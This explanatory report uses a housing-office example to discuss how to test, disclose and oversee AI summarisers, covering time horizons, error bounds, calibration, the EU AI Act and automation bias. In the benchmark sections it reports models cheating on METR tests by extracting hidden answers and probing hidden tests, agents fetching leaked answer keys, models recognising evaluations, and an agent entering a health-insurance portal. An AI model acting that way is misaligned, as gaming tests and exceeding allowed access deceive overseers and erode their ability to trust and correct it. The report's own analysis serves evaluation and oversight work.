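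Quite different kinds of failure can also produce the same 50% horizon. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent using the older model GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. At least on these tasks, real agents' failures fall somewhere between the fixed and random failures in the housing example.

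METR cautions that a horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it, and that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It adds that the people who set the times were skilled but new to the project, so a three-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in three hours. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its task set, which had 228 tasks after METR (2026) enlarged it in January. Only 31 of those took people eight hours or longer, so the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound based on little data.

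The tasks also differ from most work in having clear instructions and results that software can check. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse where the work needed judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Progress seems to have continued on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

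The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from OpenAI's operations suggest much shorter horizons in real work. He says the length of task that OpenAI's AI completed with 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. He relies on what companies chose to publish, but his conclusion agrees with METR's warning about messy tasks. A housing office can learn from METR's chart that an AI's ability depends on the success rate the office demands, but not how often a summary will omit a letter.

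### How many clean summaries are enough?

The office has to test summaries of its own files, and it can calculate how many it needs with simple arithmetic. Suppose caseworkers check n summaries and find no serious errors. If the true error rate is r and the cases are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − r)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives approximately 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with the result.

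So 300 clean summaries are compatible with a true rate of up to 1%, or ten serious errors a week if the system summarizes 1,000 files a week. Lowering that upper bound to 0.1%, or one error a week, takes 3,000 clean summaries. If the caseworkers find a single error in 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%. In the earlier example of a proper reliability claim, three errors in 1,500 files give an estimated rate of 0.2%, but the true rate could be as high as about 0.5%.

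This calculation works only if the test files resemble the files the office will handle. Suppose 5% of the office's files contain a doctor's letter. A random sample of 300 then includes about 15 such files, and 15 clean results are compatible with an error rate of up to 18% on that kind of file. The office could report that serious errors affect at most 1% of summaries while the system leaves out nearly one doctor's letter in five. To get a bound of 1% for files with doctors' letters, the office needs clean results on 300 of those files.

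A test is also more informative when its cases are independent. If the office runs one file 300 times, it learns how consistent the system is on that file but almost nothing about how it handles others. Three hundred files from one caseworker may share the same layout and kinds of letters. Testing past files from several districts and months would be better, and quicker than waiting for new ones.

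The people who check the summaries can also make mistakes. If they catch only 80% of serious errors, finding none in 300 summaries is still consistent with a true error rate of up to 1.25%. If the office adjusts the system after a failure and retests it on the same 300 files until they all pass, it has fitted the system to those files and needs new ones to establish the bound.

### Looking for rare and severe failures

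Counting cases without failures becomes impractical when an adopter needs a very low failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a catastrophe. Engineers therefore also try to provoke failures, a practice called accelerated testing, which Pan and colleagues adapt to AI. A tester can use the system more intensively than normal, give it difficult or misleading inputs, or disturb the environment it works in.

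The housing office could base its test inputs on its failure mode and effects analysis. The test set might include faint scans, handwritten letters, two tenants with the same surname, letters that quote an old payment date, and files with a page missing. The office could also put a doctor's letter in the middle of 80 pages about a broken boiler and check whether the system's output mentions it.

Testing should also include interrupting the system's tools. In the Princeton study, the test software made 20% of tool calls go wrong, most often by simulating a timeout or a server error and occasionally by returning incomplete data. Rabanser and colleagues say a good research agent tries again, looks for another source and reports what it could not reach. A brittle one may assume from the error that there was nothing to find. In the housing office, the summary could report that a tenant has no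 medical letters when the search for them had timed out.

Models handled most of these technical faults well. They had more trouble with rewording, particularly on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues used an AI model to rewrite each instruction the way people type, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, while keeping all the information. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy, probably because an airline booking system allows only a few valid actions, whereas an agent that misreads an open question can search for the wrong thing and build on the mistake. This is another reason to prefer a fixed form to an open chat window. If the office uses a chat window, it should test it with questions as caseworkers actually type them.

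A stress test finds what breaks the system, but its failure rate differs from the rate in ordinary use because the tester has deliberately included many hard cases. The office can estimate how often these failures occur in ordinary use if it knows how common each hard case is. If the system loses 20% of faint doctors' letters and 2% of files contain one, it makes this error in 0.4% of files, or four a week. The office also needs to test a random sample of files, because a stress test can't cover failures that nobody imagined.

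### When a system's confidence is useful

If the system could flag its own doubtful summaries, caseworkers could spend their time on those. Many models will give a confidence figure when asked. These figures are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the summaries marked 80% are right. To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues grouped results by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its success rate. They asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it had finished a task, because self-assessment is the only method available to most people who use these models through a normal interface.

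A system can be well calibrated and still not help anyone choose what to check. Suppose 90% of summaries are right and the system marks every one of them "90% confident". Its calibration is perfect, but caseworkers have no reason to check one summary before another. A second system that marks the right summaries 95% and the wrong ones 30% would be far more useful, because caseworkers could check the low-confidence ones first. Separating right answers from wrong ones in this way is called discrimination. It is measured by AUROC, the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

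Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but has stayed about the same or worsened on GAIA. In Princeton's scores, the most accurate agent scored 0.80 for calibration but only 0.54 for discrimination, so its confidence was almost useless for deciding what to check.

The Brier score only partly reflects this problem. The system that marks everything 90% would score 0.91, close to the 0.99 of the system that separates good summaries from bad. Princeton's most accurate agent, right 80% of the time, had a Brier score of 0.81. It would have scored 0.84 by stating 80% confidence on every task. An adopter that plans to check only low-confidence outputs should therefore ask for the discrimination figure separately, and measure it on its own cases.

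The confidence scores are useful to the housing office only if summaries with serious errors score lower than the rest. They may not, because a system that missed the doctor's letter could still give a high score to a summary without it. Caseworkers can test this by checking the 100 lowest-scoring summaries and 100 chosen at random. If they find as many serious errors in the random batch, the scores are not worth using.

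### Flawed and leaked benchmarks

Errors in a test can give a false picture of a system's reliability. The airline part of τ-bench originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, such as incorrect answers in the key or ambiguous instructions, so the Princeton study used only the remaining 26. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the corrected one, accuracy was significantly higher for all agents on the corrected set, and predictability was better for nearly every agent. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

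Leaks, by contrast, make a system look better than it is. On GAIA, Princeton found that agents could reach a file that contained the correct answers along with the task. Some folder names revealed which benchmark the agents were taking, and many agents went straight to websites that had copies of the answers. The same audit found faults that hindered the agents, including missing software that made them fail on every spreadsheet. Princeton fixed these problems for the final version, but they show how much a score can depend on details that are rarely reported with it.

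When the system and the answer key disagree, someone at the housing office should reread the file before marking the system wrong. During tests, the system should not have access to the caseworkers' own notes on past cases. Otherwise it can copy them, and its summary will look much better than the one it would write for a new tenant. The office should not give the supplier its final test files either, because the supplier may tune the product to them.

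### Systems that cheat or recognise a test

More capable systems can exploit a test in ways its designers did not foresee. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it planted code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

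The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. Counting them as failures, its usual method, gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It also believes the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats.

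An adopter that sees only one of these figures cannot know about the other two. It should ask a supplier how often the system broke the rules of a test and how the tester scored those runs. Knowing who controlled the publication also helps. OpenAI's legal and communications staff reviewed and approved METR's post under a confidentiality agreement. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

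A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. METR saw signs of this awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR found it reassuring that the model's misconduct was so easy to see. It said it could become more concerned if a future model showed much less misconduct, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

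A system's ability to recognise a test is mainly a problem when testing for dangerous abilities and misconduct, and nobody has shown that a summariser would read files more carefully because they looked like part of a test. Still, it takes little effort to make the office's test hard to recognise. The office can use real files in their usual format, remove words such as "test" and "sample" from the folder names, and send the files through the same software and at the same pace as ordinary work. A silent trial on live cases removes most of the remaining difference, since the system receives the same files in the same way as it would in use.

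## Telling people about the risks

After testing, the housing office knows roughly how often its summaries contain a serious error and which letters the system tends to miss. Caseworkers need this information to decide which pages to open. Tenants need it too, but mostly they need a way to get a mistake corrected before it causes them to lose their homes. "Disclosure" covers at least four acts, with different audiences, timing and purposes.

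| Who tells whom | When | What | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to adopter | Before purchase and before each update | Capabilities, limits and test results | Choose another product, narrow the use, or plan its own tests |
| Adopter to its staff | Before first use, and after each new kind of error | Known weak spots and how to check for them | Open the right pages, overrule the system, report errors |
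| Adopter to the people affected | Before a decision about them | What the AI does in their case and how to correct it | Supply a missing fact, ask for a full reading, refuse, appeal |
| Anyone who finds a failure to authorities and victims | As soon as they know of it | What happened, when, and to whom | Stop the harm, investigate, seek a remedy |

### What the developer owes the adopter

An adopter needs the developer's information before it signs a contract, while it can still buy something else. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems (those who develop a system and put it on the market) to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, the input data it needs, and the human oversight it requires. With such instructions, the housing office might learn before buying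 that nobody has tested the product on scanned forms.

Article 13 does not yet apply in December 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. Until then, an adopter has to get most of this information through its contract.

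Even a supplier willing to disclose risks may not have the information. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank on the example of recruitment software built on another company's language model. The software's provider must comply with the high-risk duties, but the model's developer holds some of the evidence and may keep it secret. Without that evidence, the provider cannot document the system's limits, the employer struggles to oversee it, and a rejected applicant may not get the meaningful explanation they are owed under Article 86. The example is simplified, so it shows where information can go missing but not how often it does.

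### What caseworkers need to know

Before caseworkers see their first summary, the office should tell them what its tests found, in a form they can act on: "The system misses about one in five faint doctors' letters, so open the scans if the summary lists fewer documents than the file." They also need to know that they may overrule a summary, where to report errors, and how much time they have for checking. They can follow the advice to open scans only if the weekly quota leaves time for it.

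Staff can also object. A caseworker who knows how often a transfer depends on a medical letter may think that missing one in five is unacceptable, and the office is better off hearing that before launch than after an appeal.

### What Article 50 requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the AI Act applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It contains four main duties:

- Providers of systems that deal directly with people, such as chatbots, must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
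- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way.
- Deployers, the Act's word for adopters, must inform people whom they expose to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation.
- Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI text that they publish on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

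Most of these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), so all four duties now apply. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

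If an office in the EU let tenants book repairs through a chatbot, the chatbot would have to identify itself as AI. That duty applies to direct interaction, and tenants never deal with the system that summarises their files. Mondaq lists two exceptions to the duty that come close to this case: tools that merely assist a human who gives the final response, and internal assistants used by trained staff. The summariser's provider may still have to mark the text in machine-readable form, but this doesn't help a tenant who never sees the text. She could therefore be told that AI is booking her repairs but not that it is summarising her eviction file. The Act also requires that people be told when a high-risk system helps to decide about them, but that requirement is among the postponed rules. For now, an office that wants tenants to catch its mistakes has to tell them more than Article 50 requires.

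### A useless notice and a useful one

The housing office could satisfy its conscience with this:

> We may use artificial intelligence to improve our services. AI can make mistakes. By continuing with your application, you accept this.

A tenant can't tell from this whether AI had anything to do with her file, what sort of mistake to look for, or whom to call. She can't really refuse either, since she needs somewhere to live. A better notice would go out with the letter that acknowledges her application:

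> We use AI to summarise the documents in your file. A caseworker reads the summary and decides about your transfer. When we tested the system on 1,500 typed files, 3 summaries had a mistake that could have changed a case. The system does not read handwriting well, so a caseworker reads handwritten letters. The next page lists every document we have from you. If one is missing or has the wrong date, you can call us by 14 May, and a caseworker will then read your whole file before we decide. You can also ask us not to use AI for your file, and you will keep your place in the queue.

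The list of documents is probably the most useful part, because the tenant knows she sent a doctor's letter in March even if the summary omits it. The error rate is less useful to her, although a tenants' adviser could ask how the office arrived at it. The deadline matters because a correction is much more useful before the decision than after it.

The office also needs enough staff to keep its promises. If one tenant in twenty refuses AI, caseworkers have 50 more files a week to read in full. Without the staff for that, the office would in practice be offering tenants a choice between AI and a longer wait.

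The wording about human oversight needs care too. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* reports a survey experiment that varied what people were told about a medical AI device. When the description included oversight by a health professional, the odds that participants would want to use the device were 47% higher, and the odds that they would seek a second opinion were 25% lower. So mentioning human review can lead people to check less for themselves, which is reasonable only if the review works. If the caseworker reads only the summary, the office should not write that she "reviews your file".

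The office can find out what tenants misunderstand before it launches anything. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, surveyed families while testing an AI model for infants' kidney scans. They found that families did not know how the model would be used in their care, and used those concerns to help design its interface.

### What 114 consent documents left out

Medical researchers have more practice than most in explaining risks, because they need each participant's informed consent. Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined the consent documents of 114 trials that involved AI in *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*. They found the trials in June 2025 by searching ClinicalTrials.gov, an American registry that publishes such documents.

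Every consent form guaranteed the right to withdraw, and 101 covered the benefits of the trial. But 66 of the forms (58%) left out the type of AI or what the researchers would use it for. Only 34 of the public registry entries lacked details of the AI method, so some research teams had published information that they left out of their consent forms.

The documents covered risks less well than benefits. In 21 trials (18%) they didn't mention risk at all, and in another 42 they stated that there were no additional risks. They mentioned privacy in 26 trials, clinical or physical harm in 21, and operational or technical risks in just 3. Some researchers who mentioned clinical harm may have been thinking of the AI's mistakes, and "no additional risks" may sometimes have been accurate, since Su and colleagues rated 62 of the trials as low-risk. Even so, very few of the documents mentioned that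 the technology itself might fail.

Su and colleagues also measured whether an ordinary reader could read the documents easily. To meet their standards, a document could run to at most 15,000 characters, or about ten minutes' reading, and had to score below 13 (the start of college) on an index that uses long words to estimate the schooling a reader needs. Only 16 documents (14%) met both standards. Most of the documents were short enough but too difficult. Thirteen included a visual aid, but only one of those aids explained what the AI did. Documents for riskier trials were no easier to read, but this comparison is weak because the sample included only three high-risk trials.

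In 51 documents, participants could find nothing about what would happen to their data if they withdrew, and only 4 documents offered them a choice.

The study is limited because the versions in the registry may differ from what participants received, and researchers may have explained more in person. Su and colleagues also did not test whether anyone understood the documents. They propose a checklist under which researchers would state the AI's role and how much it does on its own, give risks the same prominence as benefits, and tell participants when the system changes. The housing office could also tell people when the developer replaces the model.

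### What disclosure does to trust

An office may keep its notice vague because it fears that tenants will trust it less if it is honest. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found across 13 experiments that people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI were consistently trusted less than those that did not. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that in these experiments students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, investors' trust in firms fell by 18% when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%.

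Disclosing AI use still lowered trust when people said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed the output. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, though it fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. Schilke and Reimann argue that it falls because people see using AI as less legitimate, a departure from how the work ought to be done.

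Later research has mostly reached the same conclusion. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites similar penalties for news but effects in both directions for advertising. All of that evidence comes from American, Dutch and British samples.

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, found that the effect of disclosure on readers' trust depended on how detailed it was. Participants read news articles with no disclosure, then articles with either a one-line or a detailed disclosure. The one-line version made little difference to trust scores, while the detailed version lowered them for lifestyle articles but not for political ones. The share of sessions that ended with a decision to subscribe was 50% without disclosure, 44% with one line and 28% with detail. Readers checked sources more often after either kind of disclosure,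 and 22 of them preferred the detailed version.

The study was small, with 34 people in the analysis. Everyone read the articles without disclosure first, so some of the extra source-checking may have come from getting used to the task. Participants also said they checked sources mainly because they were curious about the topic. The researchers excluded six of the original 40 participants because they had not noticed or read the disclosure in at least one session, despite being told to read it. Tenants with a pile of official post are likely to miss even more. Many participants suggested a short notice with more detail for those who want it, which would suit the housing office as long as the short notice includes the phone number.

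The timing of disclosure also affects trust. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,500 people who read public health messages. Disclosing AI use at the start made the message less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information, but the institution kept its credibility. When people learned of the AI afterwards, their trust in the source fell substantially. Schilke and Reimann likewise found that exposure by a third party damaged trust more than disclosure did.

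### Does disclosure punish honesty?

These results support a serious objection to disclosure. If two offices use the same system and only one tells its tenants, that office loses trust while the other keeps it. The risk of exposure doesn't necessarily change this. Suppose, with invented figures, that an office loses 16 points of trust if it discloses and 24 if it is exposed. Staying silent then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below two-thirds. A voluntary rule therefore rewards concealment wherever outsiders seldom find out. A compulsory rule removes the silent office's advantage if somebody enforces it, although offices still lose trust when they disclose.

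Defenders of disclosure can reply that people need the information to check a summary or refuse it, and that they can do both while trusting the office less. Some of the lost trust may also have been misplaced. A tenant who assumes that a caseworker read all 80 pages of her file is too confident if the caseworker read only one. But the drop in trust is too indiscriminate to count as a correction, since it happens even when AI has only proofread the text. The people in the public health experiment who learned less were also worse off themselves.

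Not every patient wants to know whether their doctor used AI. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared his doctor to a plumber, whose choice of tools did not concern him. Another wanted to be told if AI had influenced his doctor's opinion.

The case for disclosure seems stronger when the recipient can act on the information and has a lot to lose. A tenant facing eviction can supply a missing letter and cannot easily find another landlord, so the office should tell her it uses AI and accept the loss of trust. When the office uses AI to tidy the notes of an internal meeting, she has nothing to check, and a general statement on its website would be enough. It is unclear whether disclosure will continue to reduce trust. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less* raises the possibility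 that disclosure will seem less suspect as AI becomes more common.

### Why a warning is not a repair

A warning can lower people's trust in a system without reducing its influence on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. One group saw no label, and the other three each saw a different banner throughout the conversation. The first banner stated that the chatbot was AI. The second stated that it might agree with users even when they were wrong. The third repeated that warning and added that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

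The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The stronger warnings reduced trust slightly, by at most 0.18 standard deviations, but did not reliably make people less sure that they were right or more willing to repair the conflict. Small effects, of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, remain possible. Because flattery concerns a person's view of herself, the finding may not apply to a caseworker reading about someone else's rent. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether a label such as "may make mistakes" is equally weak against invented facts.

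A label disclosing AI use may affect how people read the output, but it doesn't change the output itself. For example, Pan and colleagues cite the nonexistent references and fabricated court quotation in Deloitte Australia's 2025 report for the Australian government. An academic found the errors after publication. Deloitte then issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of generative AI, and it agreed to repay part of its fee. If the first version had included that disclosure, officials might have checked the footnotes sooner, but the references would still have been false until someone looked them up and corrected them.

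An organisation may be liable for its chatbot's errors even if it provides accurate information elsewhere. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on the airline's chatbot, which had wrongly advised that travellers could claim a bereavement fare after booking. The chatbot had linked to a page on the airline's website that gave the correct rule. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed, held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

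The decision does not bind other courts, and it did not depend on a warning label. But having the correct rule one click away did not excuse Air Canada, so "AI can make mistakes" would be a weak defence for an office that evicted someone over a misdated payment. The warning could even count against the office by showing that the office knew about the risk.

### Telling people after a failure

Disclosure after a failure loses value quickly. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified Australia on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. An authority told within days can close the route, preserve the logs and work out whether anyone's records were involved. After ten weeks, the route may have been open the whole time and some logs may be gone. A notice to OpenAI's own customers about the risks of agents could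 not have replaced notifying Australia, since neither the Australian authorities nor the patients were its customers in the matter.

The housing office should decide in advance who makes that decision. Suppose the office discovers that a faulty scanner setting hid some medical letters from the system for two weeks, while the system summarised 2,000 files. The supplier needs a description of the fault, and the office's regulator or auditor needs the dates and the number of files. The tenants need to know that their case may have gone wrong, which document to send again, and that the office has suspended any eviction based on those summaries. If tenants have 28 days to appeal, a letter that arrives after ten weeks is too late unless the office also reopens the appeals.

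## Adding human checks, and how well they work

A caseworker who compares a summary with the file can notice that the summary omits the doctor's letter, and the office can correct it before anyone decides on the transfer. How well this check protects tenants depends on what the caseworker sees, when she sees it and how many of the serious errors she finds.

### Before the system acts, or after

A human in the loop reviews every output, while a human on the loop watches a system that acts without waiting for approval. An office can also have staff review only some outputs: those the system flags, those in a risky category, or a random sample.

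| Arrangement | What the person sees | When they can step in | Cost in the housing office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Every summary, with its file | Before the summary takes effect | About 83 hours a week, at five minutes a file |
| Review of selected cases | The selected summaries, with their files | Before those summaries take effect, but not before the others do | About 17 hours a week for 200 files |
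| Human on the loop | Logs, alerts and a sample of finished actions | After the system has acted | A few hours of monitoring, plus the cost of undoing mistakes |

A human on the loop is useful only while someone can still undo the action. If the system books a plumber for the wrong flat, a person who sees the booking an hour later can cancel it. If it sends an eviction notice to the wrong tenant, the office can withdraw the notice, but the tenant has already read it. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) therefore reserves the human on the loop for low-risk uses and puts a human in the loop for medium and high risks.

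An office does not have to aim for full automation. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) write in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that, for many hospital uses, keeping a human in the loop may be the right arrangement permanently.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can stop a bad summary only if she has all of the following:

- Competence: she knows which facts can change a case and how the system tends to fail.
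- Time: her quota leaves room to open the file.
- Access to the source material: she can see the scans and the rent ledger as well as the summary.
- Authority to refuse: she can reject a summary without asking the manager who bought the system.
- No penalty for refusing: her performance figures do not suffer when she rejects a summary and reads the file instead.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) sort such conditions into two groups. To monitor a system, overseers must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must be able and willing to act, and have a workable action available. A caseworker with full authority to reject a summary has no workable action if rejecting it means reading 80 pages when she has 40 files due on Friday. Gaube and colleagues also warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting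 AI outputs quickly.

*The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (Government Communications, 2025) uses an invented example to show how a check weakens when these conditions are missing. Sarah, a British manager, has to check an AI tool's scores for job applications. Her training was optional, the scores and the reasons for them look plausible, and she assumes her employer would not supply a tool that didn't work, so she changes nothing. If every manager does the same, the check becomes a formality, and any bias in the scores carries over into hiring.

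### How many errors get through

In the earlier example, serious errors occur at a rate of 1%, or ten a week. The share of them that a check finds, called the catch rate, determines how many reach a decision.

| Check | Serious errors left each week |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| One reviewer who catches 40% | 6 |
| One reviewer who catches 80% | 2 |
| Two reviewers who each catch 80%, with independent misses | 0.4 |
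| Two reviewers who each catch 80% and miss the same errors | 2 |
| One reviewer who catches 80%, but sees only flagged files that hold 60% of the errors | 5.2 |

With a single reviewer, the number of errors left is 10 × (1 − s × c), where s is the share of errors in the files she reviews and c is the share of those she catches. When the flags cover 60% of the errors, even a perfect reviewer leaves four, because she never sees those summaries. Better reviewing could therefore remove at most 1.2 of the 5.2 remaining errors, while better flags could remove up to 3.2.

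Reviewing every file for five minutes takes about 83 hours a week, which is more than two full-time jobs. It catches eight errors, or roughly one for every ten hours of work. If reviewers check only 200 flagged files, the work takes about 17 hours and catches 4.8 errors, or one for every three and a half hours. In this example, selective review finds more errors per hour but misses more than twice as many in total.

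A random selection of 200 files would contain only about two errors, and the reviewer would catch 1.6 of them. The office should still check some unflagged files at random, because otherwise it can't learn how many errors the flags miss. A model's stated confidence may separate good summaries from bad ones only weakly, so the office may do better to flag files for handwriting, unusual length or a mismatch in the number of documents.

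Five minutes is also optimistic for checking an 80-page file. A reviewer may be able to compare a list of documents with the scans in that time, but not read the scans. If a proper check took 20 minutes, full review would take 333 hours a week, and the summaries might save no time.

Reviewers can add errors as well as remove them. If they wrongly "correct" half a percent of the 990 error-free summaries, they create about five new mistakes, more than the two a good reviewer leaves uncorrected. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI extracted quality measures from hospital records. When the AI and the human abstractor disagreed, the human was wrong in nearly half the cases. The office should have a third person settle a sample of disagreements instead of assuming the reviewer is right.

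### Checks that miss the same errors

A second reviewer helps only by finding what the first one missed. If she catches 80% of the two errors the first reviewer misses each week, 0.4 remain per week, or about one every two and a half weeks. If both reviewers miss the same errors, for example because they both skip handwritten enclosures, two errors remain every week and the office has paid for 167 hours of review instead of 83. Most pairs probably fall between these extremes. For example, a second reviewer who catches 40% of the remaining errors would leave 1.2 per week.

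Reviewers tend to miss the same things when they start from the same misleading material. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which wrong computer prompts made readers miss cancers they had identified without the prompts. Similarly, if a housing summary mentions only rent, two caseworkers reviewing the case in turn could both look only at the rent ledger.

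Two reviewers may also rely on each other. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring process with two designated overseers and found that neither might take responsibility. One remedy is to give each reviewer a different job. In the housing office, one could compare the list of documents with the scans, without reading the summary, while the other checked dates and amounts against the ledger.

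### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence gives good reason to reject it. It leads reviewers to catch fewer errors than their competence would suggest.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half the physicians unaltered recommendations and planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to the other half.

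Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the planted errors did not affect scores on the three cases without errors, they lowered scores on the flawed cases by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may have avoided the errors because they didn't read its advice.

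Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

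These figures don't translate directly into a catch rate for the housing office. The researchers made half the advice wrong in one study and 30% of the later suggestions wrong in the other, whereas a caseworker would see one bad summary in a hundred. She could be less alert when errors are so rare, and Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* warns that rare mistakes may be harder to detect. But participants in such experiments can't harm a real patient, so they may take less care than they would at work.

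Some studies find less harm. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had medical experts judge whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), more than the 29 in which the advice corrected a mistake. Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

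*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested for copying in a randomised trial with real consultations, and found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians with and without the chatbot's help. This offers some reassurance against wholesale copying, but comparing the notes on average would probably miss a few cases in which a physician accepted a bad suggestion.

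### Do sources and warnings help?

One remedy is to have the AI cite its sources so that the reviewer can check them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 dermatology physicians making 736 decisions. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an AI answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their answer.

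The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Most of the harm occurred when the AI was wrong but a citation seemed to support it. In those cases, the physicians kept their own correct answer only 8 out of 23 times, compared with 23 out of 25 when no citation seemed to support the wrong answer. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the misleading citations at random, so those questions may have been harder in other ways too.

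A summary might give a caseworker the wrong payment date and cite page 14 for it. The citation saves her time if she opens page 14 and sees that the date is that of a letter. If she takes the page number as proof that somebody has checked the date, the citation makes the error harder to catch.

Warnings tied to the particular case look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases alongside ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light signal. The ratings came from three other language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only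 the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

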